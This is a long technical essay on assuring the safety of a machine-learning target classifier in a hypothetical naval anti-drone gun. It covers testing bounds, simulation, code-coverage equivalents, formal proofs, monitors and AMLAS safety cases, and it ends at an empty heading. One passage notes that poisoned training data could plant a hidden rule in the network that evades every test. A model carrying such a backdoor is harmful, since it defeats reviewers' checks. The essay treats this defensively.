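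Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a programme that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. It seems that engineers should at least try to quantify the reliability of the gun's classifier.

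The Department of Defense has considered changing its approach to hazard analysis for AI. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a January 2021 draft of MIL-STD-882F, the next edition of MIL-STD-882. According to the draft's cover letter, software hazard analysis had assumed deterministic software, and this assumption no longer held. The drafters were developing a separate criticality index for AI, which suggests that they meant to extend the existing method instead of replacing it with failure rates. AEDC's rules of May 2026 still refer to MIL-STD-882E, with its 2023 change.

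A new index would help a programme decide how much work to do on the classifier, but engineers would still need a measured error rate for the fault tree.

### What error-free trials can show

Suppose a classifier is wrong in a fraction p of encounters, and a team tests it on n independent encounters. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest error rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

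(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes a test without an error, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper bound on its error rate. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would finish without an error. A bound of one in a thousand requires 3,000 error-free trials, and a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million.

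If the gun's developers test the classifier on 3,000 friendly encounters and find no errors, they can claim an average error rate below about 0.1%. But if the test has the same mix of conditions as service, only 5% of those encounters, or 150, involve a damaged aircraft returning during an attack. For those encounters, the developers can only claim an error rate below about 2% (3/150).

The fault tree's invented error rate there was 0.0181, which is within the bound. A classifier with that rate would have a 6.5% chance of making no errors in all 150 encounters. The error-free test therefore doesn't rule out the classifier that raised the mishap probability to 72 times the estimate that assumed independent failures.

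In a typical test of 3,000 encounters, that classifier would make about three errors, nearly all of them in the bad condition. The engineers would learn more from this result than from a test with no errors, even though it looks worse. Three errors in the 150 encounters in the bad condition suggest an error rate of about 2% there, with an upper bound of about 5%, and they show where the problem is.

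To bound the error rate in the bad condition at 0.001, the developers need 3,000 error-free trials in that condition. They would have to record about 60,000 friendly encounters to get that many by chance, so it makes more sense to stage the trials. Pilots can fly a low, unusual approach, but they can't safely reproduce every kind of battle damage.

The trials must also be independent, and pictures from the same flight are not. If a test uses m pictures from each flight and the correlation between errors on two pictures from the same flight is ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly

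n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 30 pictures from each of 100 flights and a correlation of 0.5 between pictures from the same flight, the 3,000 pictures are equivalent to about 194 independent trials. The upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%.

Selecting a classifier by its test result can also make it look more accurate than it is. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.001 has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 3,000 trials. If developers tested 20 such classifiers and their errors were unrelated, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one made no errors. The developers would need new recordings to test the selected classifier fairly.

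Software engineers have long known about these limits. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* shows that classical methods of estimating reliability require an impractical amount of testing for life-critical software. It also concludes that reliability growth models, which engineers use to predict future reliability from the failures found and fixed so far, cannot avoid the need for so much testing.

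The other classic paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), observes that requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that the work was prompted by requirements for some systems to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour or per cycle. By the 3/n rule, showing this for a rate per hour would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the reliability people can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

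A short calculation shows why a clean record supports so little. If the team starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n clean trials the chance that the next n will also be clean is

(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

This is about a half for any large n. After 3,000 clean encounters, the team would have only an even chance of another 3,000.

Valiaveedu suggests describing a learned function's failure rate in each input range with a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate is. The curve narrows as results accumulate, so an official could see at once that the estimate for the bad condition is based on only 150 encounters. Valiaveedu also notes that engineers can run far more tests on software than on physical parts. However, a network with fixed weights gives the same answer every time it receives the same recording, so each new trial needs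 a new encounter, not just more computing time.

### From one encounter to the life of the gun

The fault tree gave a mishap probability for one friendly encounter. To compare it with the standard's levels, engineers need an exposure, meaning the period or number of uses that the probability covers. The Department of Defense allows several kinds, including the life of one item, flight hours and missile firings. If p is the probability per encounter, the probability of at least one mishap in N encounters is

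1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly N × p when the result is small

Suppose the gun has 200 friendly encounters in its life. If the probability of a mishap is one in a million per encounter, the lifetime probability is 0.02%, which is Remote on the appendix's figures, and the risk is Serious. If it is 7.2 in 100,000 per encounter, the lifetime probability is about 1.4%, which is Probable, and the risk is High. Under the 1998 rules, this difference would have moved the decision from the programme manager to an Assistant Secretary of the Navy. Both calculations use the same gun and the same average error rates, and differ only in that the second doesn't assume that the three protections fail independently.

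The choice of exposure can hide this difference.

| Exposure | If failures are independent | Allowing for the bad condition |
|---|---|---|
| One encounter | 0.000001: Remote, Serious | 0.000072: Remote, Serious |
| One gun's life (200 encounters) | 0.0002: Remote, Serious | 0.014: Probable, High |
| The lives of 50 guns (10,000 encounters) | 0.00995: Occasional, High | 0.52: Frequent, High |

The two estimates would fall in the same category if a programme reported risk per encounter, and also if it reported risk for the whole fleet. The Department of Defense requires programmes to document their numerical definitions of probability, so a reviewer can check which exposure they used.

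The verbal descriptions can lead to a different rating from the figures. Few people would say that a mishap with a 1.4% chance "will occur several times" in the life of one gun. The description of Remote, "unlikely, but possible", fits much better, so an analyst who used the descriptions would rate the risk as Serious even after allowing for the bad condition. The figures are the better choice because engineers have calculated a rate for the gun, but they come from an optional appendix, and a programme could argue for different figures.

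Engineers can also work backwards from the risk category they want. To bring the risk down from High to Serious, the lifetime probability of a mishap must be below 0.001, or 5 in a million per encounter. Demonstrating this by testing the whole gun would take about 600,000 friendly encounters without a mishap, which is the number 3,000 guns would have over their lifetimes.

Testing the parts separately is more practical. In the bad condition, the transponder check fails in 10% of encounters and the operator misses 80% of wrong shots. If those rates stay the same, the classifier's error rate has to fall from 0.0181 to about 0.00125. Showing this takes about 2,400 trials in the bad condition without an error. The operator's rate is much easier to estimate because it is high. If operators missed 40 wrong shots in 50 independent drills, the true rate would probably be between about two thirds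 and nine tenths. But multiplying the three rates still assumes that the failures are independent within the bad condition.

### A probability that changes with war

Berzins's objection to treating probability as constant applies here, because hostile action is far more likely in war than in peace. His 2021 project listed ten questions for further research, including how to account for changing probabilities in risk analysis and whether a game-theoretic approach could work when an enemy is active.

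The wording of MIL-STD-882E is more flexible than the practice he criticises. Engineers assess the probability of a hazard "at a given point in time", and if later evidence shows that the risk is higher or lower, an official must accept the revised risk. A programme could therefore assign different probability levels to peacetime and wartime. But the standard has no method for combining them, and a single lifetime figure can hide the difference.

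The gun's 200 friendly encounters include ten in the bad condition. Suppose all ten happen during one month of fighting, along with ten ordinary encounters. The probability of a mishap is then about 1.4% in that month and about 6 in a million across the other 180 encounters of the gun's life. A crew that had used the gun for years in peacetime would have almost no evidence about how it behaves in that month.

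The lifetime figure also assumes that the fighting happens. If planners put the chance of fighting at one in 20, the lifetime probability would fall to about 0.07% and the risk would drop from High to Serious, although the gun would be no safer. An official who signed for the lower risk would be relying on a political forecast. It is better to report the risk in war separately, because the Navy buys the gun for use in war.

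Separate estimates for each condition are the most practical reply to Berzins, because the Navy can then update only the mix of conditions, provided that the classifier's error rate within each condition stays the same. *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, similarly proposes scoring models against a mission's specific variables and approving them only for specific uses.

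Conditions can also change during a war. Kroll and Berzins ask how anyone would know when a data set has become out of date, and whether an adversary could cause the loss of performance. Making a separate estimate for each condition only partly addresses this, because an enemy can look for a condition that the analysts did not list and in which the system performs poorly.

### Worst cases and games

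An enemy who understands the gun will choose its inputs deliberately. The enemy could attack while friendly aircraft are returning, jam their transponder replies or interfere with what the sensors receive. For these cases, engineers can calculate a worst-case bound from what the enemy is able to do, without estimating how likely the enemy is to do it.

| What the enemy can do | Label × check × veto | Mishap probability per encounter |
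|---|---|---|
| Nothing, in an ordinary encounter | 0.0001 × 0.00526 × 0.0632 | 1 in 30 million |
| Time an attack to create the bad condition | 0.0181 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 1 in 690 |
| Also jam the replies | 0.0181 × 1 × 0.8 | 1 in 69 |
| Also force a wrong label | 1 × 1 × 0.8 | 4 in 5 |

In the last row, the only protection left is an operator who fails to catch 80% of wrong shots. The calculation gives the designers a good reason to add a protection that the enemy cannot easily influence, such as the programmed block on firing into the ship's own flight paths. But the bound is pessimistic, because almost any weapon looks unacceptable if the enemy can defeat most of its protections at will. It is therefore better for finding weak designs than for predicting deaths.

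In a game-theoretic analysis, engineers treat the enemy's tactics as choices that respond to the Navy's own. Suppose the classifier can use either a loose rule for labeling contacts hostile or a strict one that requires more evidence. The enemy can attack among returning friendly aircraft or disguise its drones as friendly aircraft. The table shows invented figures for the expected deaths on the Navy's side per attack.

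| | Attack among returning aircraft | Disguised drones |
|---|---|---|
| Loose rule | 6 | 1 |
| Strict rule | 2 | 5 |

If past records show disguised drones in 80% of attacks, the loose rule leads to an average of 2 deaths and the strict rule to 4.4, so the loose rule looks better in an ordinary risk analysis. But once the enemy notices that the loose rule is in use, it can attack among returning aircraft every time and cause 6 deaths, which is more than the strict rule's maximum of 5.

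The Navy can do better by mixing the rules. If each ship has a 3/8 chance of using the loose rule and the enemy can't tell which ships do, the expected number is 3.5 whichever tactic the enemy chooses:

3/8 × 6 + 5/8 × 2 = 3.5

3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 5 = 3.5

This removes the need to forecast how often the enemy will use each tactic, which answers part of Berzins's objection. Engineers still have to fill in the table, and in a real war they would not know every tactic, what the enemy values or what it knows about the gun. The example also assumes the enemy wants only to cause as many deaths as possible. Game theory is therefore most useful for checking whether a safety claim depends on the enemy continuing to behave as it has.

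### Rates from simulation

Simulation seems to offer the millions of trials that nobody can run at sea. When safety tests are not feasible, the Department of Defense allows contractors to recommend other verification methods, including models and simulations. Engineers can simulate a damaged aircraft, an attack and a failing transponder as often as they like.

However, 3 million clean simulated encounters bound the classifier's error rate in the simulator. To carry the result over to the real world, engineers have to allow for encounters where the classifier would be right in the simulation but wrong in reality:

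real error rate ≤ simulated error rate + rate of disagreement

A disagreement is an encounter that the classifier gets right in simulation and wrong in reality, or the reverse. Engineers can estimate how often this happens by recreating real recorded encounters in the simulator and comparing the results. If 300 independent pairs all agree, the 3/n rule bounds the disagreement rate at 1%. The lowest upper bound the engineers can then claim for the real error rate is about 1%, however many simulated encounters they run. To claim a bound of one in a million this way, they would need about 3 million matched pairs, each with a real encounter.

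The inequality is conservative, because some disagreements will be cases where the simulation is harder than reality. Engineers might justify a smaller allowance with a good physical argument, for example if they simulate only the radar's timing and use real recordings for everything else. A smaller allowance is harder to justify for computer-generated images, because a network may respond to details that the simulator's builders did not know were important.

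Simulation is more convincing when engineers use it to explore the joint effects of rates they have measured elsewhere. They could replay real recordings of wrong labels to operators, vary the number of other contacts and see when the veto stops working. They could also simulate only the bad condition, which requires fewer encounters. At 7.2 mishaps per 100,000 encounters, a random simulation would need about 1.4 million encounters to produce 100 mishaps, but a simulation of the bad condition alone would need about 69,000. Engineers would then multiply the resulting rate by 5%, the share of encounters in that condition, to get its contribution to the average. That share has to come from people who plan operations, and it is the figure most likely to change when a war starts.

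## Replacing code review: the evidence a trained model can offer

Testing alone can't give much confidence in the example gun's classifier, because even showing that it errs less than once in a thousand trials takes 3,000 trials without an error. With explicitly programmed software, engineers partly compensate by analysing the code. The classifier's criticality index of 1 requires code analysis, but its behaviour comes from weights that nobody can read as instructions. Engineers therefore need other evidence about what the network has learned.

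### What each index requires

MIL-STD-882E has one line on each index. A briefing published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, points out that these lines give no details of the tasks or the evidence the tasks should produce. JS-SSA supplied those details in a long table, and the right-hand column below gives some of its entries.

| Index | Required by MIL-STD-882E | Some tasks that start at this index in the JS-SSA table |
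|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety-specific testing | Trace every safety requirement to the design; run unit tests and review the results |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety-specific testing | Trace requirements to the code; execute every statement in tests |
| 2 | The same, plus analysis of the design | Separate the most critical functions from the rest; test invalid and out-of-range inputs; check simulations against real hardware and data |
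| 1 | The same, plus analysis of the code | The five tasks below |

At index 1, the engineers must also:

- follow every path through the safety functions, confirm that it leads to the intended outcome, and look for unused code
- verify that every variable and statement in the safety-critical modules has a predefined behaviour
- walk through the safety-critical code in detail
- inspect it for ways it could contribute to a fault
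- run tests that achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)

Nagy and Sivapragasam advise designers to aim for index 2, which would remove these five tasks. But tracing requirements to code is already required at index 3, so it would still apply at index 2. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that in aviation, this tracing ensures that the code fulfils each requirement and contains nothing extraneous. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that nobody can establish such a relationship between requirements and learned parameters. Independent safeguards can therefore remove some of the tasks that don't fit the classifier, but not all of them.

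### The test that index 1 adds

A decision is a point where the code chooses between outcomes, and a condition is one of the yes-or-no facts it depends on. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The gun's decision to fire has three conditions, and four tests are enough.

| Test | Label is "hostile drone" | No valid reply | No veto | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
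| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fire |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Hold |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Hold |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Hold |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the label, but their results differ, so the label matters. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for the reply and the veto.

If a programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the gun would fire when the label is hostile *or* there is no valid reply, provided that nobody vetoes, so it would fire at gulls. Test 2 catches this mistake. The weaker coverage required at index 2 might not, because two tests can achieve it, one with three yeses and one with three noes, and the faulty code passes both. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) notes that simpler coverage measures often miss such logical faults.

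Testing every combination would take eight tests here and 2ⁿ for n conditions. According to LDRA, which sells testing tools, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, so a decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 instead of 1,024. Civil aviation uses MC/DC for its most critical software.

MC/DC covers only conditions that somebody wrote. If the programmer forgot to check whether the transponder receiver was working, all four tests would still pass. Engineers find that omission by comparing the code with the requirements, which is one reason to do that as well as test the code.

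### What full coverage says about a network

Nagy and Sivapragasam think the full index 1 tasks would probably be impossible to complete for a learned function. They argue that current methods cannot analyse a trained system, and that testing every input, though possible in theory for some designs, would take too long even for small systems.

Taken literally, MC/DC is too easy for a simple network to satisfy. The network's code repeats the same weighted sum for each neuron (one unit of the network) and replaces a negative total with zero. Its decisions are questions such as "is there another input to add?" and "is the total negative?". Each has a single condition, so the tests only have to produce both answers, and one picture is usually enough. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) cites a case in which one randomly chosen input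 achieved 100% code coverage.

The gun's developers could therefore truthfully report full MC/DC for the classifier after an afternoon's work. The result would be the same for a network with random weights because, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains, most inputs run the same code. Covering each weight separately wouldn't help, because the behaviour depends on all the weights together.

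Engineers could instead treat each neuron's "is the total negative?" as a separate decision. Testing every combination of answers would cover the learned behaviour, but a network with 1,000 such neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to test. Nagy and Sivapragasam are right about the task's purpose, but a reviewer who looks only for a coverage figure may not notice that the literal test, though easy, is uninformative.

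Some learned functions have meaningful branches. A decision tree, for example, is a series of questions such as "is the speed above 60 metres a second?", and a program can convert the tree into ordinary code. MC/DC would then show whether the tests reach each question and both of its answers, but not whether 60 is the right threshold.

The program that runs the network still needs the usual code review, but the weights need separate evidence. JS-SSA's review questions cover timing problems, corrupted data and processes that interfere with one another, any of which can spoil a good network's output.

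### Asking about the data

Three of Nagy and Sivapragasam's six recommendations concern the subsystem hazard analysis (SSHA). Engineers should keep the usual hazard table, add the "Focus" column with its six interface questions, and ask how the developers assembled the training data. The paper also lists best-practice questions, such as what evidence led the developers to choose their algorithm (for example, a comparison of several algorithms on held-back data) and how the function behaves when its less important inputs are missing.

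Some questions are specific to an algorithm. The mission planner's naive Bayes classifier assumes its input attributes are independent within each category, so engineers ask whether that assumption holds.

A rough count shows why Nagy and Sivapragasam ask how many configurations appear in the training data. The planner's classifier has 17 attributes, and the team used 15,000 training examples for the related algorithms. Even if each attribute had only two values, there would be 131,072 combinations, and 15,000 examples could cover at most about 11% of them. That coverage may be enough if the remaining combinations follow the same pattern, but the developers should have to explain why they think they do.

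These questions take about the same effort for a network of any size. They can reveal a bad source of data or an untested assumption, which makes them the nearest substitute for asking a programmer to explain the code. But the answers describe how people made the model, and a sound process can still produce a network that mislabels one kind of aircraft.

### Showing that the data cover the operating conditions

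European aviation guidance makes the data part of what engineers verify. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean, based on a project to detect runways. The report divides verification into checks on the data, the learning process and the finished model. The data should be traceable to their origins and cover the whole concept of operations, meaning how and where people intend to use the system. Training should be repeatable and converge on a stable result.

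Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* lists similar safety concerns at the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command, including whether the training covers safety, whether the training and testing models are independent, and how far developers may prune a model. Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little, but it could also remove weights that matter only in the rare case of a damaged aircraft.

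To check coverage, engineers can make a grid of conditions and count the recordings in each cell. Ten conditions make 45 pairs, and if each condition has four settings, each pair has 16 combinations, for a total of 720 cells. This is manageable, especially since each recording fills 45 cells. However, the gun's bad condition combines three things: a damaged aircraft, a low and unusual approach, and an attack in progress. The recordings could include every pair of these without ever including all three together. Covering every group of three conditions takes 7,680 cells, and some of them will need staged flights to fill.

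A full cell means the network had examples to learn from, but it may not have learned from them, so engineers also need the error rate for each important cell. The work the grid requires depends on the number of conditions and flights, not on the size of the network.

### Counting active neurons

Researchers have tried to replace code coverage with neuron coverage, which measures how much of a network the tests have activated. For a set of tests T and a threshold t, it is

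coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (total number of neurons)

According to the white paper, almost any picture reaches full code coverage, whereas a high activation rate is meant to reduce the risk that the network will behave in service in ways nobody has observed. The paper also describes a method adapted from a standard technique for finding bugs in ordinary code. The method repeatedly alters the test inputs and looks for ones that change the network's internal state in a new way.

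Activating a neuron once in a test doesn't show what it does. If one picture activates neuron A and another activates neuron B, the tests have covered both neurons, but the dangerous label may appear only when both are active at the same time.

Experiments have also cast doubt on neuron coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests designed to increase it. Tests with higher coverage found fewer defects and used images that looked less natural. This doesn't rule out every measure of internal activity, but a coverage percentage should carry little weight in a safety argument.

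Neuron coverage takes little compute to measure, even for very large networks, and is modestly useful. If a group of neurons stayed inactive in every test but becomes active at sea, the network is in a state the engineers haven't tested, and they should find out why.

### Formal verification

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a network's output satisfies a property for every input in a specified region. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than testing examples from the region.

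A very small network shows how it works. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and computes

h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), y = h₁ + h₂

The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The quick way is to bound each neuron separately, but each is at most 1, so this only shows that y is at most 2. They can prove the property by splitting the problem into two cases. If a is at least as large as b, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If a is smaller, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1.

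Each additional neuron can double the number of cases. Practical tools avoid checking most of them by calculating bounds that show which neurons must stay on or off throughout the region.

The best-known early demonstration of proving properties of trained networks is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). It checked 45 networks for an experimental drone collision-avoidance system. Each network took five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scored five pieces of advice. Each had 300 hidden neurons, and treating every neuron as on or off gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, too many to check one by one. One property was that a network should never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was close, straight ahead and approaching. *Reluplex* proved some properties and found inputs that violated others.

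Tools have improved a great deal since then. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2024, and its developers report that it can handle image networks with millions of weights. But the usual property for an image network is much narrower than the ones for collision avoidance:

if |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then the label of x = the label of x⁰

Here x⁰ is one stored picture, and ε is the most any pixel may change. For the gun, this could prove that slight sensor noise won't change the label on one recording of a friendly aircraft. It wouldn't cover the same aircraft with a missing tail, because that damage changes many pixels by more than ε.

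Part of the difficulty is specifying what to prove. In the collision-avoidance system, engineers could write "straight ahead and approaching" as limits on angles and speeds, but nobody can define every picture that shows a damaged friendly aircraft, so a faster tool would have nothing to prove. If the gun's classifier also used physical measurements, engineers could try to prove that it never labels a contact longer than six metres "hostile drone", but it would be simpler to put that limit in ordinary code.

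A proof also applies only to the network the engineers analysed. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but the ship's computer rounds its numbers. If the developers compress the weights before installation, the engineers need to verify the compressed version.

### Explanations of a network's output

An explanation method is meant to show why a network gave a particular output. A common kind produces a heat map that highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the label. If the map for a recording of a drone highlights the coastline in the background, the network may have learned to recognise the test range rather than the drone.

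*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of the Pentagon's digital and AI office, treats explanations of a model's outputs as a way to control some risks. A user who sees that the reasons for an output are poor might avoid a mishap, and developers can diagnose failures more easily. Kroll and Berzins object that work on explanations often focuses too narrowly on the model's internals and neglects whether its data and assumptions deserve trust. For the mislabelled allied helicopter, a perfect explanation of the label would show the network correctly using the features it had learned to associate with hostile drones.

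Explanations can also be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that the saliency maps from some popular methods hardly changed. Such a map may show the edges of an aircraft convincingly without revealing anything about what the network learned.

Engineers can generate heat maps even for a very large network, but people still have to examine them, and 60,000 maps at ten seconds each would take about 167 hours. A better use of the maps is to suggest a possible cause for a label, which engineers can then test by changing the picture. If placing the same drone in front of open sea changes the label, they have evidence that the background affects it, and that evidence doesn't depend on the map.

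### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

All the checks described so far take place before the ship sails. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) observes that some safety considerations become apparent only once a system operates in the real world. Designers can therefore add a monitor, a separate function that looks for contacts unlike those in the training data.

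One way to detect unfamiliar contacts is to monitor the list of numbers that the network computes just before it chooses a label. The monitor measures how far this list is from the lists for the training examples and flags the contact if the distance exceeds a threshold. A low threshold catches more unfamiliar contacts but also flags many ordinary ones.

Suppose a flagged contact on the gun requires the operator's approval, so that an overloaded operator who does nothing prevents the shot. In the bad condition, the monitor flags 90% of the classifier's wrong labels and the operator wrongly approves 20% of the flagged shots. The probability of a mishap in that condition is then

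0.0181 × 0.1 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.00047

Without the monitor, the probability was 0.00145. Averaged over all friendly encounters, the monitor reduces the probability from 72 to about 24 in a million, or to about 45 in a million if it flags only half the wrong labels.

The 90% is the difficult figure to obtain. A monitor flags unfamiliar inputs, but a familiar input can still have the wrong label. The allied helicopter is in the training data with a hostile label, so the monitor will not flag it. A damaged aircraft may also resemble a drone in the numbers the monitor uses.

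A monitor meant to detect unfamiliar inputs can miss even clear differences from the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained models to estimate how likely a picture was. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to pictures like those in their training data. Other methods may do better, but engineers should test whether a monitor catches the labeling errors that concern them, not only whether it catches pictures that are obviously out of place.

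They must also decide what happens after a warning. The University of York's guidance on whole autonomous systems includes defining a minimum-risk strategy for operation outside the intended conditions and demonstrating that the system satisfies it. A delivery robot can often stop safely, but if the gun holds its fire and the unfamiliar contact is a new type of drone, people on the ship may die.

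A distance check takes much less computing time than running a large network. The approvals are harder to scale, because an attack with unfamiliar drones would produce many warnings when the operator has the least time.

### A programmed envelope

An envelope is a set of limits, written in ordinary code, on what a learned function can make the weapon do. The gun's envelope might block automatic fire at anything longer than six metres, at anything in the ship's own flight paths, and at any target if the transponder receiver failed its last test.

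Engineers can do every index 1 task on this code. The decision to fire now has six conditions, including the three original ones, so MC/DC needs at least seven tests instead of the 64 needed to cover every combination. The size of the network makes no difference, because the limits apply whatever label the network gives.

The length limit is useful because it doesn't rely on the transponder or the usual approach path, and a damaged fighter is still longer than six metres. If the limit stopped 90% of the wrong shots in the bad condition, the mishap probability would fall from 72 in a million to about 7 in a million.

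However, an aircraft seen head-on may look small to both the radar and the camera, so the length check would tend to fail on the same aircraft that the classifier mislabels. If the check missed half of those aircraft, the probability would fall only to 36 in a million. The proof about the code would still be correct, because it shows only that the gun will not fire automatically when the *measured* length is over six metres.

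The envelope also leaves the hardest choices to the network. The limits don't protect a friendly drone that falls within all of them, and firing on large enemy drones will require the operator's approval. Designers can tighten the envelope until the network can do almost no harm, but the gun may then stop very few drones. Even so, for the hazards it covers, an envelope is the best substitute for code review on this list, because it doesn't require anyone to understand what the network learned.

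### Putting the evidence into an argument

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to organise such evidence. Developers use it to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has six stages:

1. Scoping: take the safety requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole system and decide what the learned component must contribute.
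2. Safety requirements: turn that contribution into requirements for the model's performance and robustness.
3. Data management: specify what the data must contain, then collect and check them.
4. Model learning: train the model and record the reasons for the main choices.
5. Model verification: test the model on data that the developers did not use, and prove properties where possible.
6. Model deployment: install the model, and check that the whole system still meets its safety requirements and can cope with the model's errors.

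At each stage, developers write down a claim, the evidence for it, and why the evidence supports it. They follow ready-made patterns for these arguments, which makes missing pieces easier to see. A reviewer can trace the argument from the risk of shooting down an aircraft to a particular set of recordings, much as they would trace a requirement to a line of code.

The US Navy has shown interest in AMLAS. In *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems*, Lange, Coronado, Nagy and colleagues (2024) propose combining it with level of rigor. A commander would use the assurance argument to check whether the current environment lies within the training distribution and, if not, whether other evidence allows for the difference. The level of rigor would show how much confidence each part of the argument deserves, and weak rigor could undermine the argument.

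Industry is trying AMLAS too. In the conference talk *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, Murali (2026), a product safety engineer at the defence company Thales, aligned the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS. The framework becomes stricter as the system becomes more autonomous, and it includes health monitoring and watchdogs, which check that other parts are still working. The talk shows that engineers consider AMLAS relevant to naval sensors, but it does not show that a weapon has passed a safety review with it.

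AMLAS doesn't set the amount of evidence needed. The gun's developers could complete all six stages with 150 recordings of the bad condition, and their argument would have the same structure as one based on 2,400. People who write an argument that their own system is safe may also stop looking for reasons why it isn't, so somebody with no stake in the programme should try to refute each claim.

### Tracing one hazard

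The table below applies the six stages to one hazard, a wrong label in the bad condition. Meeting the target would lower the risk from High to Serious.

| Stage | Entry for the example gun |
|---|---|
| Scoping | The gun could treat a damaged friendly aircraft as a target during an attack. Mishaps must occur in fewer than 5 in a million friendly encounters |
| Safety requirements | In the bad condition, the classifier may give a wrong "hostile drone" label that lasts long enough to fire in at most 1 encounter in 800 |
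| Data management | Recordings combine damage, an unusual approach and an attack, for every friendly aircraft type. People label them without using the transponder replies |
| Model learning | Developers record how heavily training penalises this error compared with missing a drone, and who chose the ratio |
| Model verification | An independent team runs about 2,400 independent trials in the bad condition, on flights the developers have never used, with no errors |
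| Model deployment | A monitor flags unfamiliar contacts, and the gun fires on them only if the operator approves |

The limit of 1 in 800 assumes no help from the monitor. If the monitor and the operator performed as well as in the earlier calculation, the classifier could make an error in about 1 encounter in 260 and the gun would still meet the safety target. The team would then need only about 780 error-free trials.

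But the team would also have to prove that the monitor flags 90% of wrong labels. At one wrong label in 260 trials, collecting 50 to test it on takes about 13,000 trials. The team could get more errors from an earlier, worse version of the classifier, but a monitor that catches those might miss the errors the current version still makes. It is therefore safer to set the classifier's requirement as if there were no monitor and treat the monitor as extra protection.

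### Index 1 tasks with no equivalent

Engineers can do the five index 1 tasks on the program that runs the network. For the weights, the results are much less complete.

| Index 1 task | Closest equivalent for the weights |
|---|---|
| Follow every path and look for unused code | None |
| Verify that every variable and statement has a predefined behaviour | None |
| Walk through the code in detail | Partial: questions about the data and training; explanation methods |
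| Inspect for contributions to faults | Partial: a search for missing conditions and wrong labels; tests of each weak group |
| Achieve MC/DC | Partial: tests across combinations of operating conditions; proofs for regions that engineers can specify |

Individual weights have no predefined behaviour to verify them against. The lack of an equivalent to path analysis is more worrying, because that analysis helps to find functions nobody asked for. If someone secretly adds a rule to ordinary code that makes the gun ignore any drone with a certain marking, a reviewer has a good chance of noticing the unexplained branch. An enemy who tampered with the training data could teach the network the same rule, but it would be spread across many weights, and the classifier could pass every test that didn't include the marking.

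An envelope can limit only the actions that such a hidden rule causes. It can stop the gun from firing at a large aircraft, but it can't make the gun fire at a drone that the classifier has learned to label as clutter.

JS-SSA allows a programme to adapt the table of tasks if the acquirer and the developer both approve, so the Navy could formally accept substitute tasks for the classifier. Any required task the programme then fails to complete still counts towards the risk. Mutuel reports that the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has begun updating its software safety regulation for AI, including how engineers determine the level of rigor. A new table could make the substitutes consistent between programmes, but somebody would still have to accept the risk from the two tasks that have no equivalent.

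## Presenting the analysis to the review board and repeating it after retraining

The programme manager takes the finished analysis of the example gun to the Navy's review board. If the gun contained only explicitly programmed software, the board's judgement of that software would mostly stay valid until someone changed the code. The board's judgement of the classifier can go out of date when the developers retrain the network or the ship sails somewhere new.

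### What the programme submits

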